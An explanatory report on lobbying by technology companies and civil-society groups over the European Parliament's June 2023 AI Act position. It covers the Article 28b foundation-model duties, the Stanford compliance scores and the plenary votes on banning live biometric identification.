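# Lobbying on the European Parliament's June 2023 AI Act position and its foundation-model rules

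## What did Parliament adopt on 14 June 2023?

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its own version of the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and the EU's institutions reached political agreement on it in December 2023. Parliament's version added a full ban on live biometric identification in public places and duties for the developers of foundation models, the large multi-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Technology companies and civil-society groups both lobbied over the text. The final law also contains duties for such models, which the Council of the EU describes as already applicable, but they differ from those in Parliament's version.

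### How the EU makes a law, and how the 2021 proposal sorted AI

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The Parliament, whose members (MEPs) citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, then amend it separately. Once each has a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, to try to agree on one text, on which Parliament and Council must both vote again. A position is a starting point for these negotiations and is not binding on companies.

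The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use into four levels of risk, which a Daily Sabah news report lists as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. The Commission proposed to ban unacceptable uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk uses would stay legal but carry strict duties of transparency, oversight and security. The Commission listed these uses fairly precisely, including biometric identification and the management of critical infrastructure. Meyer (2023) points out in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* that the proposal mentioned chatbots only once, as needing "minimum transparency obligations".

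A scheme of this kind classifies systems by their use, but a large language model has no fixed use. The same model can write a recipe or rank job applicants. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) explain that this makes testing difficult because a conventional risk analysis starts from the context of use, which is hard to define for a foundation model. They attribute the debate over whether to class all such models as high-risk to this difficulty. Under the 2021 draft, a firm that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have had to meet the high-risk obligations. The model's developer, who alone knew how it had been trained, would have had to do little more than "cooperate, as appropriate".

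The Council addressed general-purpose AI first. In May 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council's meetings, circulated a draft (Council of the EU, 2022) with a new title on "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems whose provider intends them for generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. The version for ministers, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2022), followed in November. Under its Article 4b, certain requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk system, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written an implementing act (secondary legislation) specifying how those requirements applied. Member states supervise such acts and, according to the note to ministers, would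 "keep the final say".

Ministers adopted this as the Council's position on 6 December 2022. Their ambassadors had settled the wording on 18 November, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. So when the governments went into the talks, they had agreed in principle to regulate general-purpose AI but had put off deciding nearly all of the actual rules.

### From high-risk chatbots to a separate category

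Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared responsibility for the AI Act. Their rapporteurs, the MEPs who draft a committee's text and negotiate it with the other political groups, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. They presented a draft report in April 2022, and MEPs submitted more than 3,000 amendments to the proposal.

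Two of these amendments would have put text generators on the high-risk list. Tiulkanov's *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* identified them as numbers 3237 and 3238, from Tudorache and Benifei and their respective colleagues. The first covered systems meant to produce, from limited human input, complex text that a reader would wrongly take for authentic human writing, such as a news article. By February 2023 the plan was public and drawing criticism. The Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU Is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) objected that chatbots mostly do harmless things like writing recipes and scripts. In March the rapporteurs were still proposing high-risk status for systems that write complex text without human oversight, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying. Axel Voss, a German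 conservative MEP, replied that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all." He had a point about the design, because most entries on the list named a setting in which a bad decision hurts someone, while this one named a type of output, whatever its purpose.

On 14 March the rapporteurs proposed a set of duties for general-purpose AI as such. Meyer, citing the news site Euractiv, wrote that the provider of a model like GPT-4 would have had to submit the model to external audits of its performance, predictability, safety and interpretability, document the risks it could not mitigate, and check the training data for biases. These duties made the high-risk entry unnecessary, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 26 April that the rapporteurs had deleted it.

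The Reuters article *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, by Coulter and Mukherjee, describes the last stage as an eleven-day scramble. As late as February, Tudorache had told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. On 17 April he and Benifei proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, which won support across the parties. MEPs rejected a stricter proposal from Voss that would have required companies to get the rights holders' permission first. Svenja Hahn, a liberal MEP, called the outcome "innovation-friendly" because it set requirements for transparency and quality without the high-risk label.

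The eleven days explain the copyright clause better than they explain the rest, because the March text already included the risk documentation, the work on biases and the outside scrutiny. In that text, the rapporteurs also defined "general purpose AI" in nearly the same words that the June text used to define a foundation model.

The two committees approved the package on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). The full Parliament voted on 14 June. According to the minutes of that sitting, published as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament, 2023), MEPs approved the amended text and then, at Tudorache's request, sent the file back to the committees for negotiations with the other institutions. Sending it back kept Parliament's first reading open, so the text it had adopted was a mandate for its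 negotiators.

### What Article 28b required

The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), consists of 771 numbered amendments to the Commission's proposal. Amendment 168 defines a foundation model as one whose developer trained it on a large and broad body of data and designed it for "generality of output", and which people can adapt to many different tasks. The definition has no threshold for size or computing power, so it covers a small laboratory's model as well as GPT-4. It excludes models built for a narrower set of applications that cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Parliament kept "general purpose AI system" as a separate term for finished systems, which may or may not contain a foundation model.

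Amendment 399 inserted Article 28b, which set obligations for the provider of a foundation model, meaning the company or other body that develops the model and puts it on the market. Paragraph 1 required the provider to comply before release, whether the model was standalone, built into a product, offered as an online service, or released under a free and open-source licence. The text exempted many open-source AI components from the Act, but amendment 164 withheld that exemption from foundation models.

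Paragraph 2 contained seven duties. The provider had to:

- (a) show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to democracy and the rule of law, and to the environment, and document the risks it could not remove;
- (b) use only datasets under appropriate data governance, which included checking whether the sources were suitable and whether they carried biases;
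- (c) build the model to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how far people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout its life, and assess those levels by extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts;
- (d) apply standards for cutting energy use, resource use and waste, once such standards existed, and make it possible to measure and log the model's energy consumption;
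- (e) write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that companies building on the model could meet their own obligations;
- (f) set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance, with some freedom to experiment in how it did so;
- (g) register the model in an EU database.

The registration form, in an annex, asked for more than the word "register" suggests. It wanted a description of the data sources, the computing power and training time, the model's results on public or industry benchmarks, the outcome of internal and external tests, and the risks that remained, with an explanation of why the provider could not mitigate them. (The annex refers to registration under point (e) of Article 28b, when the duty sits in point (g). The drafters had been in a hurry.)

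Paragraph 3 obliged providers to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release. Paragraph 4 added three duties for providers of models used in generative AI, meaning systems specifically intended to produce content such as text, images, audio or video. They had to meet the Act's transparency rules, so that people would know a machine had made the content. They had to train and design the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, without prejudice to freedom of expression. They also had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of training data under copyright. Companies that specialised someone else's foundation model into a generative system had the same three duties.

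Amendment 651 set the fine for a breach at up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, so the percentage applied to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The text set higher maximum fines for some other breaches, with up to €40 million or 7% for using AI for a banned practice and up to €20 million or 4% for breaking the data or transparency rules for high-risk systems.

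Parliament wrote in recital 60g, part of the explanatory preamble, that the duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". Their content is fairly close to that of the high-risk regime, which also requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation and quality management. The main difference is who checks compliance. In recital 60h, Parliament acknowledged that expertise in formally certifying such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed. It relied on developers' internal assessments and named independent evaluators as one suitable measure. If reports of the March draft are accurate, external audits had gone from a requirement in that draft to an example by June. Parliament's version was still much firmer than the Council's. A later note from the Council of the EU (2023) draws the same contrast, saying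 that Parliament set its requirements for models "directly in the legal text".

### What the provider of a GPT-4-class model would have had to do

Suppose Article 28b had been in force when a company was developing a model like GPT-4, to offer as a chatbot and as a paid service for other developers. Before training, the company would have reviewed its data sources for suitability and bias. During development, it would have tested the model for foreseeable harms, such as helping with fraud or giving discriminatory answers, probably with some outside experts, and documented both its fixes and the problems it could not fix. It would have recorded the energy used in training. Before launch, it would have completed the technical file and the instructions for its business customers, set up a quality management system, and registered the model. Because the model generates text, the company would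 also have had to build in safeguards against illegal output, tell users that the text was machine-generated, and publish the copyright summary.

Article 28b would not have required a provider to obtain a regulator's approval or observe a waiting period before releasing a foundation model. Authorities could have asked for the technical documentation afterwards.

A foundation model's developer would also have had obligations after launch. If a customer built the model into a tool for screening job applicants, a high-risk use, the customer would have become the provider of a high-risk system, and the developer would have had to give it documentation, technical access or other assistance. For models that customers access through an online interface, recital 60f extends this cooperation for as long as the service is provided.

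Much of this work was already common practice at the large laboratories, but disclosure was contentious. The registration form had explicit entries for computing power and data sources. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI had withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety.

### How existing models measured up

The day after the plenary vote, a group at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which tried to measure how far companies' practices were from the draft's requirements. The group extracted 22 requirements for foundation-model providers from Parliament's text and kept the 12 that an outsider could judge from public information: three on data, two on computing resources, four on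 the model itself and three on deployment. They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, for a maximum total of 48. The two lead authors independently scored ten providers' flagship models and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the whole team then settled the differences.

No provider came near full marks. Tech Brew (2023) gives the totals for four of the models:

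| Model | Provider | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Hugging Face / BigScience | 36 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 |

Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha each scored below a quarter of the maximum. Providers tended to do poorly on the copyright status of training data, energy use, risk mitigation, and evaluation. None of the ten explained why its remaining risks could not be mitigated, as the registration form would have required. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that because providers often did not disclose how well their mitigations worked, "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are."

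Scores also differed by release strategy. Developers who published their models openly did well on data and computing, with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, getting 19 points out of 20. Companies that controlled access did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 got 11 out of 12. Bommasani and colleagues argued that compliance was within reach, because taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives 42 out of 48. That is a little generous. The two companies were at opposite ends of the open–closed range and, as the researchers acknowledge, releasing a model openly makes its later use harder to monitor, so a single provider could not simply combine their strengths.

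The scores are best read as a measure of disclosure in mid-2023. A provider that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would have scored badly, even though several of the duties in Article 28b were owed to customers and authorities and did not require publication. On the other hand, as the study acknowledges, the totals understate how hard full compliance would have been, because the ten requirements it left out include some of the most substantive. The group also based its scales on its own reading of the draft, which had no official guidance. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) recounts that in the months after the test the group "extensively engaged with EU legislators" on the Act, while the companies it had graded were making their own case in Brussels.

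## What did OpenAI, Google and Microsoft ask for?

By the time Parliament voted, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had been lobbying over general-purpose AI for at least a year. Most of the evidence of what they wanted comes from papers that the Commission and the Swedish government released after freedom-of-information requests, many of them made by Corporate Europe Observatory. In May 2023, for instance, the group requested all correspondence about the Act since January between outside parties and three units of the Commission's digital department (Vranken, 2023, *Meetings on the AI Act*). The group describes itself as a "research and campaign group" that works to expose and challenge corporate influence on EU policy, so its quotations from company papers are better evidence than its judgements of what the papers achieved.

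### The 2022 argument: regulate the use

At a Politico event in April 2022, Google vice-president Marian Croak argued that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Google sponsored the event, and Benifei and Voss also appeared. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a paper sent to the Commission on 11 July, in which Google wrote that the requirements on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for a general-purpose system. Perrigo (2023), in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, reports that in the same period Google called such systems "purpose neutral" and concluded that they "are not themselves high-risk".

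Microsoft went further. Schyns reports that Microsoft and its co-signatories argued in an open letter to the Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, that the Act did not need separate rules for general-purpose AI. BSA, a software lobby group that Microsoft founded, urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals and wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. The United States government made a similar point to the Czech government in a non-paper in September 2022.

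This argument is strong because the AI Act is built around how AI is used. A company can use one model to draft a job advertisement and to reject applicants, but only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. The firm that builds or runs the recruitment tool knows who the applicants are and whether a person checks the results, while the model's developer may know neither. Parliament accepted part of this argument. In a recital on high-risk systems in its June text, published on EUR-Lex, it described deployers as "best placed to understand" how a system will be used in practice.

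In April 2023 more than 50 institutions and experts replied in an open letter that only the developer can inspect the model and change it. One signatory, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said that exempting general-purpose AI would let the companies that decide how the models work escape scrutiny. The duties would then fall on smaller firms further down the chain. The secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign the BSA letter, and that the alliance had advised them against it. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, told Perrigo that even the people who create these models "don't actually know what they can and can't do", which would mean that customers, who have less access, know even less.

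The companies' argument is a good reason not to label every general-purpose model high-risk, but a much weaker reason to exempt developers from all duties. A developer can check its training data for bias, secure the model and document it without knowing who will use it. The open letter's claim that a provider could not comply with any high-risk requirement without knowing a tool's purpose was therefore too strong.

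### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI became involved later. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time investigation published six days after Parliament's vote, reports that three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The Commission's record of the meeting notes the employees' concern that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An unnamed Commission source told Time that officials left the meeting thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", but that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

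It did so in September, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. OpenAI started from the same premise as Google: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company then made five fairly specific requests.

The first request concerned the Council's draft. The French presidency's text exempted a general-purpose system if its provider had explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in the instructions, but withdrew the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that a provider could keep its exemption by not looking for misuse. It proposed replacing the second clause with requirements to periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The objection was a good criticism of the drafting, and the proposed solution also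 suited OpenAI, which believed that it already met the condition on ruling out high-risk uses and wrote at length about its monitoring of customers.

OpenAI also objected to a clause in the April 2022 draft report by Parliament's rapporteurs. The clause would have classed a system as high-risk if it generated text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or certain realistic audio and video of existing people. OpenAI warned that this could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E "inherently high-risk". It suggested relying instead on Article 52, the Act's rule on telling people they are dealing with AI or AI-made content.

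The other three requests were about how the high-risk rules would work:

- A provider should not need a new conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) after changing a system to make it safer, unless it could reasonably expect the change to cause harm. If harm appeared later, the provider would have to undo the change and have it assessed.
- The high-risk entries for education and employment should cover only systems with a "material impact" on a person's opportunities. OpenAI wanted to keep out tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit.
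- The EU should be able to add uses to the high-risk list quickly, and also to remove them. OpenAI welcomed a Czech proposal of July 2022 to let the Commission delete entries.

OpenAI told Time that it wrote the paper "at the request of policymakers", to describe how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft as it then stood. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, read the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasted of its safety work but refused when anyone proposed making that work a legal minimum. His reading is a little harsher than the text supports, since OpenAI did propose writing assessment and mitigation into the law. But it proposed them as conditions for exemption from the other duties, and providers would have judged for themselves whether they met those conditions.

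### What OpenAI got in the June text

Time reported that OpenAI had proposed several amendments that "were later made to the final text" (Parliament's negotiating position) and that its lobbying appeared to have succeeded. But OpenAI's success in shaping that position was uneven.

| OpenAI's request, 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the high-risk entry for content that "falsely appears" human-made | Entry gone | Yes |
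| Exempt general-purpose systems whose providers rule out high-risk uses and act against misuse | No automatic high-risk status, but separate duties for all foundation models | In part |
| No new assessment after safety updates | No exemption for safety updates, only for changes planned in the first risk assessment | Mostly not |
| Limit the education and employment entries to systems with a material impact | A general test of "significant risk" | Largely |
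| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list | Power granted | Yes |

Time's strongest example is the dropped entry. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-rights groups, who reviewed the white paper for Time. OpenAI did get the result it wanted, but it is harder to establish that the paper was the cause, because OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council, while the clause was Parliament's. The rapporteurs also kept the entry for at least six more months, then replaced it with their own duties for general-purpose AI. Parliament's definition of a deepfake still uses the words "falsely appear", but it covers audio, images and video, not text.

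Several political groups held OpenAI's view on automatic high-risk status before it wrote its white paper. MEPs had to submit amendments by June 2022. Schyns recounts that the Greens and the Left wanted to class systems with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group would have required the original providers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the centre-right European People's Party wanted a limited assessment. The conservative ECR group would have left general-purpose systems outside the Act unless they fell under it for another reason. Google had been lobbying by then, so these amendments do not rule out industry influence, but they make OpenAI's white paper an unlikely origin of the groups' view.

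Parliament also imposed requirements that OpenAI had not proposed. Article 28b made compulsory the risk assessment and mitigation that OpenAI had offered in return for an exemption, and added duties on data, documentation and registration. A company spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI supported the late introduction of foundation models as a separate category. That is plausible, since the category kept its models from being classed as high-risk, but it does not mean that OpenAI supported every duty that came with it.

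The result on education and employment was more mixed than the table shows. OpenAI had suggested covering only systems "intended to make decisions" about hiring, promotion or dismissal. Parliament's recital on employment is wider, covering systems that make such decisions "or materially influence" them. But Parliament also changed the general rule so that a system on the high-risk list would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to send a reasoned notification to the authorities, who would have three months to object. The provider could be fined if it had misclassified the system and released it before that deadline. A tool for drafting job descriptions would probably not have counted as high-risk. Leufer told Time that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI",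 and the significant-risk test is the nearest match in the June text.

Parliament helped only indirectly with safety updates. It redefined "substantial modification" to exclude changes that the provider had foreseen or planned in its initial risk assessment. A provider of a high-risk system could have planned for routine updates, but an urgent, unforeseen repair might still have required a new assessment. The power to remove uses from the high-risk list clearly matches what OpenAI asked for, though OpenAI had credited the idea to the Czech presidency.

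### What the companies said in public

OpenAI continued its contacts while Parliament's text took shape, demonstrating ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials on 31 March 2023. According to the Commission's record, an OpenAI employee said that "learning by operating", meaning releasing a model and adjusting it based on how people use it, "is of great importance". OpenAI also said it could instruct its models to refuse requests for information such as how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had already shown ways around such refusals.

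Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had given her a similar presentation and asked for "flexibility". She met members of Microsoft's ethics team in March, and they wanted voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. That month, Microsoft also called for rules focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to Commission minutes.

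Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was meanwhile calling for regulation. On 16 May he told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Later that month he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act, and that OpenAI would try to comply but might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He soon withdrew the threat, saying the company had no plans to leave. Altman's public position did not strictly contradict the white paper, since someone can want licences for the most powerful systems and still think that GPT-3 should not count as high-risk. But he told his audiences far more about the need for rules than about the exemptions OpenAI had requested.

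Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more conciliatory. He met Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, and they announced a voluntary AI Pact, under which companies would make unenforceable commitments before the Act took effect. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Pichai met three commissioners in one day. Microsoft's president visited the Commission a month after Pichai met Breton.

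### The autumn 2023 papers on Article 28b

After Parliament adopted its position, the companies turned to the member states. Papers that the Swedish government released to Corporate Europe Observatory show that the companies proposed exact wording for changes to Article 28b and other provisions. Microsoft, which had seen no need for a section on general-purpose AI a year earlier, now welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach" and tried to narrow it.

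Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not placed on the market. The provision on experts was already fairly weak, because Article 28b named evaluation with independent experts only as one possible method. Deleting it, however, would have let a developer rely entirely on its own staff and still follow the law's recommendations. The US government took a middle position in an August non-paper, suggesting that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

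Google's proposal would have narrowed the rules much more. In early September, Google wrote that they should apply "only [to] the most capable foundation models", and only when someone deployed these for high-risk uses. The developer of even a very powerful model would therefore have had no duties until a customer put it to a high-risk use. The proposal adapted the 2022 argument to Parliament's new category of foundation models.

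Both companies also objected to three kinds of disclosure:

- Copyright. Microsoft called the duty to publish information on copyrighted training data "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Meta thought the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright.
- Energy. Microsoft wanted the text to refer to "energy efficiency" and not to "environmental impact". Google and Meta objected to the environmental reporting as well.
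- Chatbots. Microsoft wanted the transparency rules to cover only images, audio and video, and Google only deepfakes. Either change would have excluded text, and with it many chatbots.

The last request is in tension with OpenAI's 2022 paper, which argued that Parliament could safely drop the high-risk entry because the transparency rules would ensure people knew when they were dealing with AI. A year later, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, wanted those rules to exclude text, ChatGPT's main output.

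Microsoft also supported Parliament's significant-risk test but opposed the notification requirement. It argued that supervisors lacked the staff to handle notifications, and that companies should instead keep their assessments on file and show them on request.

Meta made the most elaborate submission, a 134-page table that it sent to the member states. The table had four columns, like the one the negotiators were using. Three held the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's versions. In the fourth, where the official table would have the draft agreement, Meta put its own wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles, with reasons. A national official could have copied a line into a government's position, though nothing in the table itself shows that anyone did. Few civil-society groups would have had the resources to produce such a table.

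On 13 October Microsoft sent governments an "updated position", asking for rules that covered "only […] the most capable category of models". Four days later the press reported that the negotiators were considering a separate tier for very capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the closed talks. The timing makes this quite likely, but Microsoft's wording is weaker evidence than the group suggests, since Google had already written of "the most capable foundation models" in early September. Google asked the negotiators to reject the new tier, comparing it to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of running crash tests.

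### Counting meetings and money

Corporate Europe Observatory puts the technology sector's spending on EU lobbying at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, a rise of 16%. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* later reported a 55.6% increase over four years, which implies about €151 million. These totals cover lobbying on every EU law that affects the sector, so they are a poor guide to what companies spent on the AI Act.

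Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings with lobbyists that MEPs had published, using data collected on 12 October 2023 by Parltrack, a parliamentary data project. It included meetings whose title or related field mentioned AI. MEPs had registered 277 such meetings in 2023, 225 of them before the June vote. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277, or two thirds, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society accounted for about one in ten. The busiest month was March, when the rapporteurs proposed duties for general-purpose AI, with 67 meetings. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven.

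These records are incomplete. Schyns notes that only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs (the MEPs who negotiate a file for the other political groups) had to report their meetings, while assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not. In her earlier count, up to January 2023, no member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group had reported any meetings on AI. "Industry" is also a broad category. Siemens and Bosch were among the ten most frequent visitors in that count, and the European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18 meetings, behind Google with 28. A meeting record usually does not show what the lobbyist asked for, and freedom-of-information requests cannot provide this information because they do not cover individual MEPs.

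The imbalance was greater at the Commission. Commissioners and their close advisers reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten. Corporate Europe Observatory put industry's share at 86% in November and repeated that figure in December in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023), but in March 2024 it put the share for 2023 at 78%.

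The group did not publish a reason for the change, but the dates suggest that the first figure covers part of 2023 and the second all of it. The 86% figure dates from before the year had ended, and Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* gave the group's numbers as those for "so far this year". If the method stayed the same, the Commission must have reported at least ten more meetings with people outside industry to bring the share down that far. The lower figure is the better one to cite for 2023 as a whole, and it still means that industry had more than three quarters of the meetings.

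## What did civil society press for, and what became of the biometric ban?

Civil-society groups had about a tenth of the meetings on AI that MEPs registered in 2023, and they worked largely through coalitions, petitions and open letters. Eighty organisations and a quarter of a million people supported their main campaign on biometrics, Reclaim Your Face, according to *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), a statement from the European Digital Rights network (EDRi).

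EDRi also wanted accessibility requirements, stronger assessments of AI's effect on fundamental rights, and a ban on using AI to push migrants back at borders. Access Now sought bans on automated risk assessment in migration procedures and on predictive systems used to curtail migration. It opposed any exemption for national security, police or migration authorities. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked for a stronger role for civil society in enforcement and, in *Big win for fundamental rights*, regretted that Parliament had not agreed to one. Parliament also rejected the migration bans, and Caterina Rodelli of Access Now accused it of drawing "a thick line between the haves and the have nots".

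### The April 2023 letter on general-purpose AI

A partly different group led the work on general-purpose AI. The April 2023 letter came with a policy brief by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Yale and elsewhere. The Mozilla Foundation, whose Maximilian Gahntz was a co-author, counted 57 institutional and individual signatories. The signatories objected to a gap in the Commission's draft that would automatically keep systems designed without a specific use, such as ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 and Bard, out of the high-risk category.

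The researchers argued that a general-purpose model's risks carry over into the products built on it, and that the makers of those products cannot deal with them effectively. The second claim is fair for flaws in the training data but too strong for some harms, since an employer can have a person check every rejection. The researchers also opposed letting a developer shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The Council's exemption for providers who ruled out high-risk uses would have allowed roughly that. They warned that if the law endorsed narrow methods of evaluation, compliance could become a "superficial checkbox exercise".

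Article 28b met much of this, and providers could not use a disclaimer to avoid its duties. But Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, had called for the Act to regulate general-purpose models as "high risk", and Parliament's text did not go that far, or as far as the rapporteurs' earlier drafts.

The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, was more worried about definitions. It urged the negotiators to keep a broad definition of general-purpose AI so that the law would cover not only ChatGPT but also systems that can act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals, or plan over a longer period.

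### From three exceptions to none

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned the police from doing this live in public places, except to find victims of crime or missing children, prevent imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, or find suspects in offences covered by the European arrest warrant. The police could still have searched recordings, under the rules for high-risk AI systems.

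EDRi objected that the Commission's draft would have permitted cameras "on every street to look for crimes including smuggling exotic plants". The arrest-warrant list does include trafficking in endangered plants, but the draft also required authorisation and limits on time and place, so "every street" overstates what it would have allowed police to do.

Parliament's June text removed the exceptions and extended the ban beyond police to private users such as shops. Its definitions widened the ban further. They defined a publicly accessible space as any "publicly or privately owned physical place accessible to the public", and "real-time" identification as identification "without a significant delay". The Commission's definition had included "limited short delays" to prevent circumvention, and Parliament deleted "short". The definition of remote identification still excluded verification,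 such as unlocking a phone with one's face.

Under a separate rule for recordings, Parliament banned identifying people from them except by law enforcement, for prosecuting serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). EDRi had wanted a full ban for recordings too, arguing that identification after the event can be just as harmful. For instance, a search of old footage can reveal who attended a protest.

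### The plenary votes on exceptions

The two committees had backed the biometric bans by 57 votes to 36, with 10 abstentions, as Biometric Update reported in May, but the ban was still vulnerable in plenary. According to Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations*, citing Euractiv, the four main political groups had agreed in April not to table amendments, but had allowed the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) some flexibility on remote identification. The EPP used this flexibility to propose restoring the exceptions. Other groups called this a breach of the deal, while an EPP representative said the flexibility included the right to table amendments.

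The move surprised MEPs because the EPP had already obtained the concession on recordings, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*. Its amendment would have allowed live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, or detect criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant.

| Question put to MEPs on 14 June 2023 | For | Against | Abstentions |
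|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full ban on live identification | 335 | 235 | not reported |
| Allow it for missing children (amendment 801) | 268 | 300 | 48 |
| Add a recital saying the benefits could outweigh the risks | 233 | 327 | not reported |
| Ban automated surveillance of behaviour as well | 277 | 306 | 38 |

*MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) gives the first and third tallies. The second is from AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that campaigned for the exception, and the fourth is from *Historic vote* (2023), a statement by Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP who supported the wider ban. EDRi gives margins ranging from 38 to 94 votes for the biometric votes. The upper figure matches the vote on the recital, but the other tallies show that the range was slightly wider.

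Amendment 801 was probably part of the EPP's package. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists a vote on a first part of it, as an addition after Article 5, which suggests that MEPs voted on missing children separately from terrorism and wanted criminals. It would have passed if 17 of the MEPs who voted against it had switched sides. The EPP held only about a quarter of the seats, so many of the 268 votes in favour must have come from other groups. Parliament's negotiators therefore had a clear mandate for a full ban, but the governments could see that only a narrow majority opposed the most sympathetic exception.

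### The arguments for and against exceptions

In the European Parliament's debate on 13 June (*Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023), the Dutch EPP member Jeroen Lenaers said lawmakers should also make sure "we can use AI to protect our citizens". He cited a figure that AMBER Alert Europe had been using, that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing. In a letter to MEPs, the group also said the committees' text let police use remote identification in money laundering and corruption cases but not to save a missing child.

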